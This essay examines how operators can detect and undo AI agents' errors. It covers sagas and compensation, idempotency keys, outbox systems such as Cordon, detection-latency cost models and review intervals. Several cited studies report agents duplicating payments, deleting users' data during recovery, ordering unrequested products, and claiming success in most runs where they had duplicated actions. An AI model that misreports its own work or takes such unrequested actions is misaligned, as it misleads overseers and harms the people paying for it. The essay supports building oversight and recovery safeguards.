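A copy the agent cannot reach may still be useless. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted its production database. Tokar (2026) recounts in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* that several of the company's backup systems did not work, and that it recovered its data from a six-hour-old snapshot made for a test system.

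Railway therefore advises customers to restore a backup to a temporary database on a regular schedule, check the data, and record how long the restore took and how old the backup was. When an error is silent, the age of the newest backup understates how far back a restore must go. In a drill on Friday morning, the bicycle-parts wholesaler would have recorded a backup age of ten hours, but the backup it needed was 82 hours old. The wholesaler should also practice restoring its oldest snapshot, because an error that has gone unnoticed for weeks may leave no other clean copy.

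## Effects that restoring data cannot reverse

The bicycle-parts wholesaler can correct every stock figure in its database, but the manufacturer still has any order that the wrong figures led to. Such an order is an *external effect*, a change in a system or person outside the operator's control. The wholesaler has to deal with it through a new action, such as a cancellation, which the manufacturer has to accept.

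### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, sort the effects of tool calls into three classes. An action is *reversible* if the operator can put everything back as it was, and *compensable* if a new action can offset the effect, as a refund offsets a payment. It is *irreversible* if neither is possible. Many actions move from one class to another as time passes:

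| Action | Reversible | Compensable | Beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Until it settles, by cancelling it | Afterwards, by a refund | Money that a bankrupt supplier can't return |
| Email | Until someone opens it, if the mail system allows a recall | Afterwards, by a correction | What the reader has learned or already done |
| Hotel booking | Until the free cancellation deadline | Afterwards, for a fee | The full price, once the night has passed |
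| Leaked password | Until someone uses it, by changing it | Afterwards, in part, by shutting the intruder out | Data the intruder has copied |

The boundary between reversible and irreversible effects is blurry. A sender who recalls an email may not know whether the recipient has already seen a preview, and Vanlightly points out that nobody can unread a message. A leaked password is easier to deal with than a leaked diagnosis, because the patient can't change the diagnosis.

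Damage can also remain after a refund. If an overpayment of €1,600 to a supplier empties a firm's account, the bank may charge an overdraft fee and reject the next salary payment. Even if the supplier refunds the €1,600 a week later, the employee will have been paid late. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, counts a double charge as an error even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was charged twice.

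Detection latency therefore affects which remedies are left. In the invoice case, editing the ledger was enough until Tuesday's payment run, and after that the firm needed the supplier's cooperation.

### Compensation and sagas

The standard method for undoing a series of external effects comes from database research. A long transaction can lock records that many shorter ones are waiting for. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of short transactions, called a *saga*. The database guarantees that either all of them complete or *compensating transactions* amend the ones that did. But other users can see the intermediate results, and act on them, before the saga has finished.

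Each step T has a compensation C. If the fourth step fails, the system runs

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

Here is a saga for an agent that books a trip to a trade fair:

| Step | Action | Compensation | Cost of compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a flight for €300 | Cancel the flight | €100 |
| 2 | Book a hotel for €400 | Cancel the hotel | Nothing until 18:00, then €400 |
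| 3 | Book a train for €60 | Cancel the train | Nothing |

The train is full, so step 3 fails. The harness cancels the hotel and then the flight, and the firm loses €100. If the agent had booked the train first and the flight last, the firm would have lost nothing. It is generally better to leave the steps that are hardest to undo until the end.

Now suppose the hotel's website does not respond to the cancellation request at 17:50. The harness then has no confirmation that the hotel received it. It should look up the booking, resend the same request, and alert a person who can phone the hotel before 18:00. If all of that fails, the hotel keeps the €400.

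Cancelling the flight as well would bring the loss to €500, with no trip. Keeping both bookings and taking a €90 taxi would cost €790 in total. That is €290 more than cancelling, for a trip the firm had been willing to buy for €760, so it is probably better to abandon the saga here and repair the plan. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a proposal for transactions across agents' tools, lists the choice between rolling back and letting an agent repair partial effects as an open research question. There is also little evidence on failed compensations. Sah and colleagues include them in their classification of faults, but their experiments only cover faults before, during and just after the original action.

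A saga starts compensating when a step fails, which makes silent errors a separate problem. Every step of the invoice agent's work succeeded, so nothing would have triggered a compensation before the accountant read her email. She would then need to know which effects to compensate. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of payments and messages. Few systems are close to doing this, and only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

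### Why agents repeat what they have already done

Restoring an agent to an earlier point also erases its memory of what it has done since. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent make a transfer at a simulated bank, then restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent paid again in all ten trials. It wrote a new reference number each time, so the bank's duplicate check did not catch the second payment. In ten trials without a restore, it never paid twice. The sample is small and the model, Qwen3-32B, is weak by current standards, but a better model would not remember the first payment either unless the harness gave it a record.

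If a duplicate check uses a key computed from the request's content, a reworded request gets a new key and passes as a new request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a design in which the key also depends on the period when the agent sends the request, so even an identical request gets a new key in a later period.

Keys can also expire before anyone detects an error, and then they no longer prevent duplicates when the work is rerun. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an interface that checks for duplicates within 24 hours by default. The accountant found the currency error after 49 hours, so if she had rerun Monday's work through such an interface, it would have treated every request as new.

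Li measured how often agents duplicate an action in 25,930 test runs with simulated services such as billing and email. The results for the six frontier models depended on what had happened to the first request:

| First request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

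When a confirmation was lost, the agents usually checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. This check fails if the first request is still on its way, because the agent finds nothing and sends the request again, and then the original arrives. Li proves that no amount of checking can prevent this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take.

Letting agents attach a key to every action that changes something reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. Without keys, duplicates are also easy to miss, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

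The keys work only if the receiving service supports them. In Sah and colleagues' tests with two small Llama models, a harness that simply retried after a lost confirmation duplicated effects in 53% of trials. Adding keys reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 tasks used services that recognized them.

Those studies injected faults. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked at failures that arose naturally in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The agents write blocks of code, and a block can crash after some of its actions have taken effect. The agent then usually rewrites the block and runs it again. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that about 25% of these recoveries do harm, with a 95% interval from 16% to 34%.

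Of the 30 confirmed harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an action, four deleted something, such as the contents of a user's existing shopping cart, and six took a new, wrong action, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. All 30 left damage that remained when the run ended. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app, and one small open model accounted for more than half of them, so the 25% figure may not apply to other work.

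Another test examined whether the harness could recognize repeats from the content of each call. This method would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, depending on how strictly it compared calls, but in none of the six with a new wrong action. It would also have matched necessary actions in 30 runs. For instance, an agent that has emptied a cart may have good reason to add the same product again.

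A restored agent may make its original mistake again, even if it repeats no payment. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would follow again. Before restarting the invoice agent, the firm would therefore have to add the missing currency rule and give the agent a list of the payments already made.

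### Undo systems for agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes one of the first attempts to apply sagas to language-model agents. The system pairs each operation with a compensation, records the dependencies between operations, and has separate agents check the results. In the paper's travel example, a failed flight booking triggers the cancellation of the related hotel and train.

The tests, from March 2025, used planning puzzles rather than real bookings. In one, a family had to reschedule a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own produced a plan that left the oven unattended. This is some evidence for the separate checks but little evidence on whether the compensations work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find each tool's compensation, and that the model could invent a wrong one. A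 developer can avoid this by specifying the compensation when adding the tool.

STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken. According to *POLAR* (2026), an undo agent reverses them if a measure of the outage's severity shows that the repair should not be kept. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on such services, recommends safeguards that can roll back an agent's actions. This method suits cloud repair because many configuration changes can be reversed exactly and outages are easy to measure. A silent error might not affect the severity measure, and STRATUS would then keep the change.

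Later systems try to avoid the need for compensation by holding actions back. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays effects that can wait, compensates for those that have already left the system if the task fails, and blocks irreversible ones until the task is ready to commit. This protection depends on classifying each action correctly. For example, it would not block a tool labeled "update calendar" that also emails every guest if the developer had marked the tool as reversible.

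*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds all of an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and makes file changes in a temporary copy. When the task ends, the system checks the whole sequence of actions and either releases everything or discards it. In 45 risky test tasks, an ordinary agent carried out the harmful action every time. Checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14 of these actions in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The team built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so Cordon would probably do worse on unfamiliar errors.

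When a reviewer approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Undoing local changes took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials, compared with 12 for the best of three Git-based methods.

Cordon can't hold back actions by tools it does not control, and once it has released a message it can only keep the information needed for a compensating action. Its checks catch only what their rules cover, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions, so a payment of the wrong amount to a genuine supplier would probably pass.

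### Delayed release

A simpler safeguard is to delay outgoing actions for a set time. Anyone who notices a mistake during the delay can cancel the action, even if it is an email. Railway's 48-hour window for deletions works this way.

A delay of length D stops an error if the detection latency T, counted from when the agent submits the action, is no longer than D. If latency follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the share of errors stopped is

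P(T ≤ D) = 1 − e^(−D/m)

The table compares a firm whose automatic checks find errors after two hours on average with one that takes ten days:

| Delay | Stopped, mean latency 2 hours | Stopped, mean latency 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 0.4% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 3% |
| 1 day | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 7 days | Over 99.9% | 50% |

A delay is therefore useful only if someone or something is likely to find the error while the action waits. In the invoice case, a 24-hour hold on Tuesday's payment run would have ended four hours before the accountant read the alert. A 30-hour hold would have given the accountant time to stop all 31 payments. If the alert itself had frozen the payments, an 11-hour hold would have been enough, because the budget check emailed the alert ten and a half hours after the run.

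That assumes the budget check counts payments that are still waiting. If it counts only money that has left the account, holding the payments also delays the alert. The same is true of errors that outsiders report, since a supplier can't complain about a payment it hasn't received. The formula will overstate the benefit if a firm uses detection latencies from errors that people noticed through their external effects.

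The cost of the delay depends on the work. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong, L the extra loss when a wrong one gets out, and c the cost of delaying one action by an hour. The expected gain per action is

pL(1 − e^(−D/m)) − cD

which is greatest at D = m × ln(pL/(cm)), provided that pL is larger than cm. With 1% of payments wrong, a loss of €800 for each one and a delay cost of €0.50 an hour, the firm that finds errors in two hours should wait about four hours. This stops 87.5% of the errors. For the firm that takes ten days, the first hour of delay would save about €0.03 per payment and cost €0.50, so it should not delay payments at all until it can find errors faster.

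Delays also add up when each action depends on the reply to the last. With a four-hour hold on each email, an agent that has to send five in sequence would need at least 20 hours, while five independent emails could all wait at the same time.

Li measured a similar trade-off for harnesses that wait before retrying a request. When late requests always arrived after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait produced the right result, with no duplicates, in 99% of runs. When they took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, a five-minute wait succeeded in 67% of runs and a one-hour wait in 84%. The one-hour wait also lengthened the average task from about three simulated minutes to 50. With keys on every action and a harness that attached them automatically, 94% of runs succeeded in a minute and a half on average. Waiting works well when delays have a short, known limit but poorly when they are occasionally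 very long, as detection latencies are.

A correct action can also become wrong while it waits to be released, for example if a supplier changes its bank details. Wang and colleagues note that a check goes out of date unless it is tied to the version of the data it examined. The harness should therefore compare the current data with that version just before releasing the action, and have the agent redo it if something relevant has changed.

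## How the cost of an undetected error grows with time

Faster detection is worth paying for only if an error does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. Some errors do nearly all their damage at once, while the damage from others grows every hour. An operator can compare the two kinds with a short formula that combines the damage from an error at each moment with the chance that it is still undetected.

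### Expected cost

Let C(t) be the total cost, including damage and repair, of an error detected t hours after onset. C(0) is the cost of an error detected immediately, and C′(t) is the rate at which the cost is rising after t hours, in euros per hour. The detection latency L differs from error to error, so the operator wants to know the average cost over all errors, E[C(L)].

A single error costs its starting amount plus every increase up to the moment of detection:

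C(L) = C(0) + ∫₀ᴸ C′(t) dt

The increase at hour t counts only if L is greater than t. Averaging over all errors therefore multiplies it by the probability that L is greater than t:

E[C(L)] = C(0) + ∫₀^∞ C′(t) P(L > t) dt

The expected damage from each additional hour is the damage an undetected error would do in that hour, multiplied by the probability that the error is still undetected. That probability, P(L > t), is the survival curve S(t), which an operator can estimate by planting errors and measuring how long each takes to detect.

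Suppose an error costs €20 even if someone catches it immediately, and staff check for errors at the end of each day. Leaving the error undetected through day 3 adds a large cost because the payment run happens that day.

| Day | Damage that day | Chance that the error is still undetected | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | 100% | €100 |
| 2 | €100 | 50% | €50 |
| 3 | €500 | 30% | €150 |
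| 4 | €100 | 10% | €10 |

The expected total cost is €330, including the initial €20. Better detection saves the most just before the period when an error costs the most. Halving the chance that an error lasts into day 3 would save €75 on that day, while halving the chance that it lasts into day 4 would save only €5.

The formula uses one cost curve for all errors. If people notice large errors sooner than small ones, an average curve will overstate the expected cost.

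### Steady growth, reuse, jumps and limits

The cost of an undetected error grows linearly with time when bad entries arrive at a steady rate and each costs the same to fix. In the invoice case, the agent made 64 wrong entries in 49 hours, or about 1.3 an hour. If correcting one costs €5 in accountant's time, the total rises by about €6.50 an hour. With linear growth, the expected cost depends only on the mean detection latency.

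The total damage from an undetected error grows with the square of time when the agent keeps repeating the error and later work keeps reusing each bad entry. Suppose an agent adds one wrong product weight an hour to a catalog, and each wrong weight spoils one shipping quote an hour from then on. After t hours there are t wrong weights with an average age of t/2 hours, so they have spoiled about t²/2 quotes. That is 50 quotes after 10 hours and 200 after 20.

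Some events make the cost jump. A jump of size J at time s adds J × P(L > s) to the expected cost. The payment run in the invoice case came about 21 hours after onset. If claiming back each of the 31 overpayments takes €20 of staff time, the jump is €620. With exponentially distributed latency and a mean of 24 hours, 42% of errors last until the payment run, so the jump adds €258 to the expected cost. With a mean of 12 hours, it adds €108. For a single error, however, only detection before the payment run avoids the jump, so cutting the latency from 22 hours to 20 would have avoided the full €620, while cutting it from 49 hours to 30 would have avoided none of it.

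The cost also rises suddenly when the last clean snapshot expires, because staff then have to reconstruct the old state instead of restoring it. The important increases can all come early, as they did when 15 systems ran Claude's malicious package within about an hour.

Finally, the cost levels off once nobody uses the data. A wrong price in a trade fair catalog does harm until the fair closes and very little afterward. Most errors combine several of these patterns.

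### When errors breed errors

Cost grows *exponentially* when each error produces further errors at a constant rate. For example, one agent might save a wrong fact to a shared knowledge base, and other agents might copy it into new documents that more agents read. The cost is C(0) × e^(gt), where g is the growth rate.

Suppose an undetected error also has a constant chance of discovery, with detection rate μ, so the mean latency is 1/μ and P(L > t) is e^(−μt). The expected cost is then

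E[C(L)] = C(0) × (1 + ∫₀^∞ g e^(gt) e^(−μt) dt) = C(0) × μ/(μ − g)

The multiplier μ/(μ − g) is finite only if g is below μ. With a mean latency of ten days, μ is 0.1 per day:

| Time for the cost to double | Growth rate g, per day | Expected multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 70 days | 0.010 | 1.1 |
| 14 days | 0.050 | 2 |
| 8 days | 0.087 | 7.5 |
| 7 days | 0.099 | 102 |
| 6.9 days or less | Over 0.1 | Infinite |

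The limit is about 6.9 days because people find half of the remaining errors in that time. If the cost of an undetected error also doubles every 6.9 days, then after each such period half as many errors remain and each costs twice as much, so every further period adds the same amount to the average cost.

No firm can lose an infinite amount, but the expected cost can still be very large. If g is twice μ and the cost stops growing at 10,000 times its starting value, the expected multiplier is 199. If it stops at a million times, the multiplier is 1,999. The average then depends mainly on the worst possible loss, and a firm may not be able to tell from past incidents how large that is.

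A typical error can cost little even when the average cost is high. The chance that the cost exceeds x times its starting value is x^(−μ/g). This is a *power law*, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the cost doubles every eight days, half of all errors cost less than 1.8 times their starting value, but about one in 200 costs more than 100 times as much, so a firm could handle dozens of errors without seeing one that expensive.

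*Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) traces the model behind this result, in which exponential growth stops after a random time, to work by Willis and Yule in 1922 on the distribution of plants and animals. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) uses a similar argument to explain why a few US counties had far more cases than the rest.

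Exponential latency is also a favorable assumption. If latency follows a lognormal distribution, in which very long delays are more common, the expected cost is infinite for any positive g. It is finite only if the cost or the latency has an upper limit. A scheduled review that reliably finds every error would limit the latency.

### Equal means, different costs

Suppose one monitoring system finds every error exactly 24 hours after it occurs. Another finds 95% of errors after one hour and the remaining 5% after 461 hours, or about 19 days. Both have a mean latency of 24 hours, since 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 461 = 24.

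If the cost of an error grows with the square of its latency L, the average cost is proportional to the average of L². That average is 24² = 576 for the steady system and 0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 461² = 10,627 for the uneven one, so the average error costs about 18 times as much under the uneven system.

The comparison changes with the shape of the cost. Each row below uses a cost curve on which an error found after 24 hours costs €240:

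| How the cost grows | Always 24 hours | 1 hour or 461 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, €10 an hour | €240 | €240 |
| Quadratic | €240 | €4,428 |
| Exponential, doubling every 24 hours | €240 | €3.6 million |
| One jump of €240 after 21 hours | €240 | €12 |
| €10 an hour for 48 hours, then nothing | €240 | €34 |

The uneven system is far better if the main danger is an error reaching tomorrow's payment run, but far worse if errors keep spreading. Mean latency cannot distinguish these cases, so an operator needs the survival curve and at least a rough idea of how the cost grows with time.

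When the cost of an error grows with the square of its detection latency L, the expected cost depends only on the mean and variance of L, because the average of L² is the squared mean plus the variance. An exponentially distributed latency has twice the expected cost of a fixed latency with the same mean. A lognormal latency with that mean and the spread that Benninghoff modeled for one company's incidents has 4.8 times the expected cost of the fixed latency.

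### The old curve of rising repair costs

Software engineers have long believed that a defect becomes much harder to fix the longer it stays in a system. They usually cite Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which used data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Its best-known chart shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before delivery in large projects, and much less in small ones.

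*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every later citation for this effect led back to Boehm's book or related work. One published table listed nine supposed studies of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. Toshiba and IBM engineers had reported ratios of more than 100 to 1 at workshops, but nobody could check their data.

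Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each defect arose, when they removed it and how long the work took. The median times rose only slightly, if at all:

| Origin of the defect | Median time if found early | Median time if found late |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes, in a requirements review | 24 minutes, in system testing |
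| Design | 11 minutes, in a design review | 14 minutes, in acceptance testing |
| Coding | 10 minutes, in a code review | 16 minutes, in acceptance testing |

Times varied so much that even the increase for requirements defects was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was for defects from the planning stage, which took eight minutes in a requirements review and 24 minutes in testing of individual components, a threefold increase and far less than a hundredfold one.

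The projects were mostly small, and all of them used the Team Software Process, a method with careful early reviews. Two of the researchers worked for the organization that developed it. The study also measures only the work of correcting software before delivery, so it leaves out payments, lost data and other damage that errors can cause once customers use the software. It gives good reason to doubt that every agent error becomes drastically harder to repair with age, but it does not show that late detection does little harm.

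### Breaches and frauds

The most widely quoted recent figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), produced with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the 602 organizations in the study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. Breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, and longer ones cost $5.65 million.

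SecureWorld attributes this difference almost entirely to speed, but the comparison isn't enough to show that. A skilled attacker may both hide for longer and steal more. Large organizations with complicated networks may also need more time and have more to lose. The total also includes the cost of detection and investigation, so a long investigation raises it even if the attacker does no further damage. IBM sells security products and services, so it has an interest in concluding that organizations should buy faster detection.

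Even at face value, the slower breaches cost only 31% more, so most of the cost seems to be fixed or to arise early. However, two averages are not enough to determine how cost grows with time.

Fraud data give more detail. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organizations they worked for. The last column below divides each median loss by the midpoint of its period:

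| Time undetected | Median loss | Approximate loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | $40,000 | $13,300 |
| 7–12 months | $100,000 | $10,500 |
| 13–18 months | $150,000 | $9,700 |
| 19–24 months | $168,000 | $7,800 |
| 25–36 months | $250,000 | $8,200 |
| 37–48 months | $429,000 | $10,100 |
| 49–60 months | $800,000 | $14,700 |
| Over 60 months | $1,115,000 | Not calculated |

Losses grow at a fairly steady rate for the first four years, as expected if someone regularly steals similar amounts. The rise after that may have more to do with who commits long frauds. Owners and executives took a median of $20,700 a month and went undetected for 23 months, compared with $6,300 a month and eight months for ordinary employees.

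A third of the frauds ended within six months, and only 5% lasted more than five years. If the medians are a rough guide to the averages, that 5% caused about four times as much total loss as the third that ended within six months, even though losses grew nearly linearly with duration.

The cost of an agent's error may grow differently, because fraudsters hide their actions and can choose how much to take. The fraud data are still evidence that the cost of a long-lasting problem can become very large without growing exponentially.

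### Documents that models edit repeatedly

The closest measurements for AI come from tests in which models keep editing the same documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. A model makes a change and then reverses it. For example, it splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is damage.

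After 20 such edits, the three best of the 19 models had damaged an average of 25% of the content. The researchers extended the test to 100 edits for four models, and GPT 5.4 did best:

| Edits | Similarity to the original | Loss per ten edits since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.7% | 20.3 points |
| 20 | 72.9% | 6.8 points |
| 50 | 66.2% | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 58.7% | 1.5 points |

The damage kept growing but slowed sharply, so the growth was not exponential. Having less of the document left to damage explains only part of the slowdown, because the share of the remaining content that was lost also fell, from 20% in the first ten edits to 3% in the last ten. The more fragile documents and edits may have failed early. The longer test also repeated the same edits, so it gave the models fewer new ways to fail than real work would.

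Average scores change smoothly, but scores in individual runs can drop suddenly. Laban and colleagues counted a failure as critical if a change and its reversal together lowered the score by at least ten points. Such failures accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss. Within 20 edits, 55% of its runs had at least one, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reviewer who finds an early version nearly perfect may therefore learn little about the next one.

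Microsoft, where the researchers work, later published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which calls the test a stress test with little human checking and points out that verification and specialized tools can reduce the damage in real products. Python code lost less than 1% on average. Newer models have appeared since the test, so the shape of the curve is more informative than the percentages.

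The curve also combines new errors with the growth of old ones. *MT-Web2Code* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines more directly how errors carry over. In the study, 13 coding agents repaired web pages over several rounds, with each round starting from the agent's own previous version. Later edits inherited early errors and made them worse. This supports the idea that errors can lead to more errors, but the study does not estimate how fast they grow over time.

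A falling success rate on long tasks is weaker evidence that errors grow over time, because a longer task also has more chances to go wrong. In *NetlistBench* (2026), a test of editing text descriptions of electronic circuits, Claude succeeded on 80% of tasks with three dependent edits and 26% of those with 15. If every edit had the same independent chance of success, the rate for 15 edits would be 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the number of edits alone could explain most of the drop. Mittal found a similar pattern in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, with success falling by a constant factor for each additional step.

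### When repair gets harder

Late detection can also make an error harder to repair. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents can still recover at different points after an error. They collected 619 failed runs of agents that operate a computer across several applications. Human annotators identified the decisive error in each run and repaired unrelated earlier mistakes. The researchers then replayed each run to a chosen point after the error and let the same model continue without a hint.

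| Steps since the error | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 29% | 17% |
| 5 | 25% | 26% | 13% |
| 10 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 15 | 14% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | 0% | 18% | 6% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three weaker models also had a recovery rate of zero at 25 steps. Hu and colleagues attribute the final drop partly to the harness, which shows the agent only its 20 most recent screenshots, so by step 25 the agent can no longer see the screen on which it made the error. If so, the error suddenly becomes harder to repair because a record is missing, much as it does when a snapshot expires.

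The gradual decline is better supported than the sudden collapse. The published rates imply that all six models together completed only five recoveries at 20 steps, so a fall to zero is a small change in absolute terms. Long runs may also contain harder tasks, which would lower the later rates even if the age of the error made no difference.

Errors that spread across applications were also harder to fix. Without hints, agents recovered from 7.0% of errors that stayed within one application and 2.5% of those that reached three or more. When told where the error began, agents usually returned to the right application, but most still failed to repair the error.

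Other errors do their full damage immediately. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) checked 30 recorded runs state by state to see when repair became impossible. In all nine cases where they could establish the exact moment, it was the wrong action itself. Another 14 errors were still repairable when the run ended. For the nine, most of the loss belongs in C(0), so faster detection would not help and an operator would have to prevent the action. The runs took place in simulated applications, which lack processes such as overnight payment settlement, so the study probably could not have found many delayed jumps.

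Dokme and colleagues also show that the number of agent calls needed for a repair depends heavily on the model. They gave agents instructions for repairing errors with a known fix, then divided the total number of agent calls, including those in failed attempts, by the number of complete recoveries. GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls per recovery and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415, about a twentyfold difference before any additional delay.

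The number of extra steps an agent takes is a poor measure of the harm from an undetected error. In Kraishan's tests, a renamed tool parameter added an average of 1.85 steps, while a plausible wrong value added only 0.56. But an agent that accepts a wrong value has no reason to take extra steps, so the second average is lower partly because damage was left unrepaired.

In *MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for agents that build computer simulations, a fault takes more work to repair once later steps depend on it. If a check finds the fault within the current step, the agent only has to retry that step, but if the fault appears later, the agent has to undo and recreate the faulty part, then restore the steps that depended on it. In one run, a wrong sign passed two layers of checks and a review, so nothing triggered a repair.

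*TRUST* (2026), a proposed framework for decentralized AI services, gives a formula for this dependence. If every piece of work feeds two others, the repair work roughly doubles with each level of dependent work below the error. It grows exponentially with time only if new levels appear at a steady pace, and it stops growing once the repair covers the whole task.

In studies of agents, researchers have measured accumulating document damage and a declining chance of repair, but not the cost of the same error at successive times. The quadratic and exponential cost curves, including the multiplier μ/(μ − g), remain models. An operator can estimate its own curve from the audit trail of a past error by listing the effects in time order and keeping a running total of their costs. For the invoice error, the curve would rise slowly except for a large jump at 06:00 on Tuesday, which suggests that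 the firm should check new entries before each payment run.

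## How often to check an agent's work

Much of an agent's work has no deadline like the payment run in the invoice case, so the operator has to choose a *review interval*, the time between checks. Checking more often takes more of reviewers' time but leaves errors less time to do damage.

### The square-root formula

Suppose errors begin at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and each does k euros of damage per hour until someone finds it. A review costs c euros and finds every error that exists at the time. With a review every T hours, the firm spends c/T an hour on reviews. An error is equally likely to begin at any point between two reviews, so it lasts T/2 hours on average, and the damage comes to λkT/2 an hour. The total is

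cost per hour = c/T + λkT/2

This is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λk/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(λk))

At that interval, the firm spends as much on reviews as it loses to errors, and the total is √(2cλk). With one error per 100 hours, €50 a review and €200 of damage an hour, the best interval is about seven hours:

| Review interval | Reviews, per hour | Damage, per hour | Total, per hour |
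|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | €50.00 | €1.00 | €51.00 |
| 3.5 hours | €14.29 | €3.50 | €17.79 |
| 7 hours | €7.14 | €7.00 | €14.14 |
| 14 hours | €3.57 | €14.00 | €17.57 |
| 24 hours | €2.08 | €24.00 | €26.08 |

The problem of how often to check comes from reliability theory, where *Optimum Checking Procedures* (Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, 1963) analyzes it for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing.

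Only the fixed cost of a review belongs in c. If a reviewer needs €20 of time to get started and another €5 for each hour of the agent's work, the firm pays the €5 per hour however often it checks. The best interval is then √(40/2), or about 4.5 hours. A program with almost no fixed cost per review can check every step as it happens, as long as it reads each step only once. If it reread the whole run at every check, it would read 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 hours of work in a ten-hour run with hourly checks, and 105 hours with half-hourly checks.

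### When a review misses errors

If each review has an independent chance p of finding an error, some errors last through several reviews. The average duration rises from T/2 to T(1/p − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

T = √(c/(λk(1/p − 1/2)))

If a reviewer misses half the errors, an error lasts 3T/2 on average. In the example, the best interval between reviews falls from seven hours to about four, and the cost rises from €14 to €24 an hour. The firm would therefore be better off with a reviewer who misses nothing, as long as that reviewer charges less than three times as much per review.

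The result reverses if the reviewer misses the same errors every time. Suppose half of all errors depend on a convention the reviewer doesn't know. The reviewer will never find those, so only the other half, which occur once per 200 hours, should count toward λ. The best interval is then ten hours. The firm should check less often and spend the savings on a different kind of check, such as comparing the ledger with bank statements. To learn which case applies, the firm can plant errors and have the work reviewed twice. The reviewer will catch some of the planted errors missed the first time only if the misses are independent.

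A check can also cause a failure in something that worked, and *An optimal choice problem for a set of checking procedures* (1992) includes this risk. Suppose 1% of reviews add a new error, perhaps because the reviewer "corrects" an entry that was right, and the next review always finds it. Each such error does kT of damage. The average is 1% of k, or €2 an hour, at any interval, because more frequent reviews introduce more errors but also remove them sooner.

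### Repeated review and one-time sampling

In these formulas, an error missed in one review can still be found in the next, but one-time sampling offers no second chance. If a firm reads 10% of each day's transcripts and never returns to the rest, sampling may never reveal an error in the other 90%, however promptly reviewers read their sample. Anthropic generally used one-time sampling to review test transcripts before August 2026.

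If customers or other outsiders find the remaining errors after 1,000 hours on average, an error lasts

0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 901 hours

In this case, reviewing a larger sample would shorten the detection delay far more than reviewing more often. Doubling the sample to 20% would shorten it by about 99 hours, while reviewing twice a day instead of once would shorten it by 36 minutes.

A firm could instead draw a new 10% sample from all its stored records every day. Each error then has a 10% chance of discovery per day and lasts 9.5 days on average. The daily work increases as the archive grows, but an error missed one day can still be found later.

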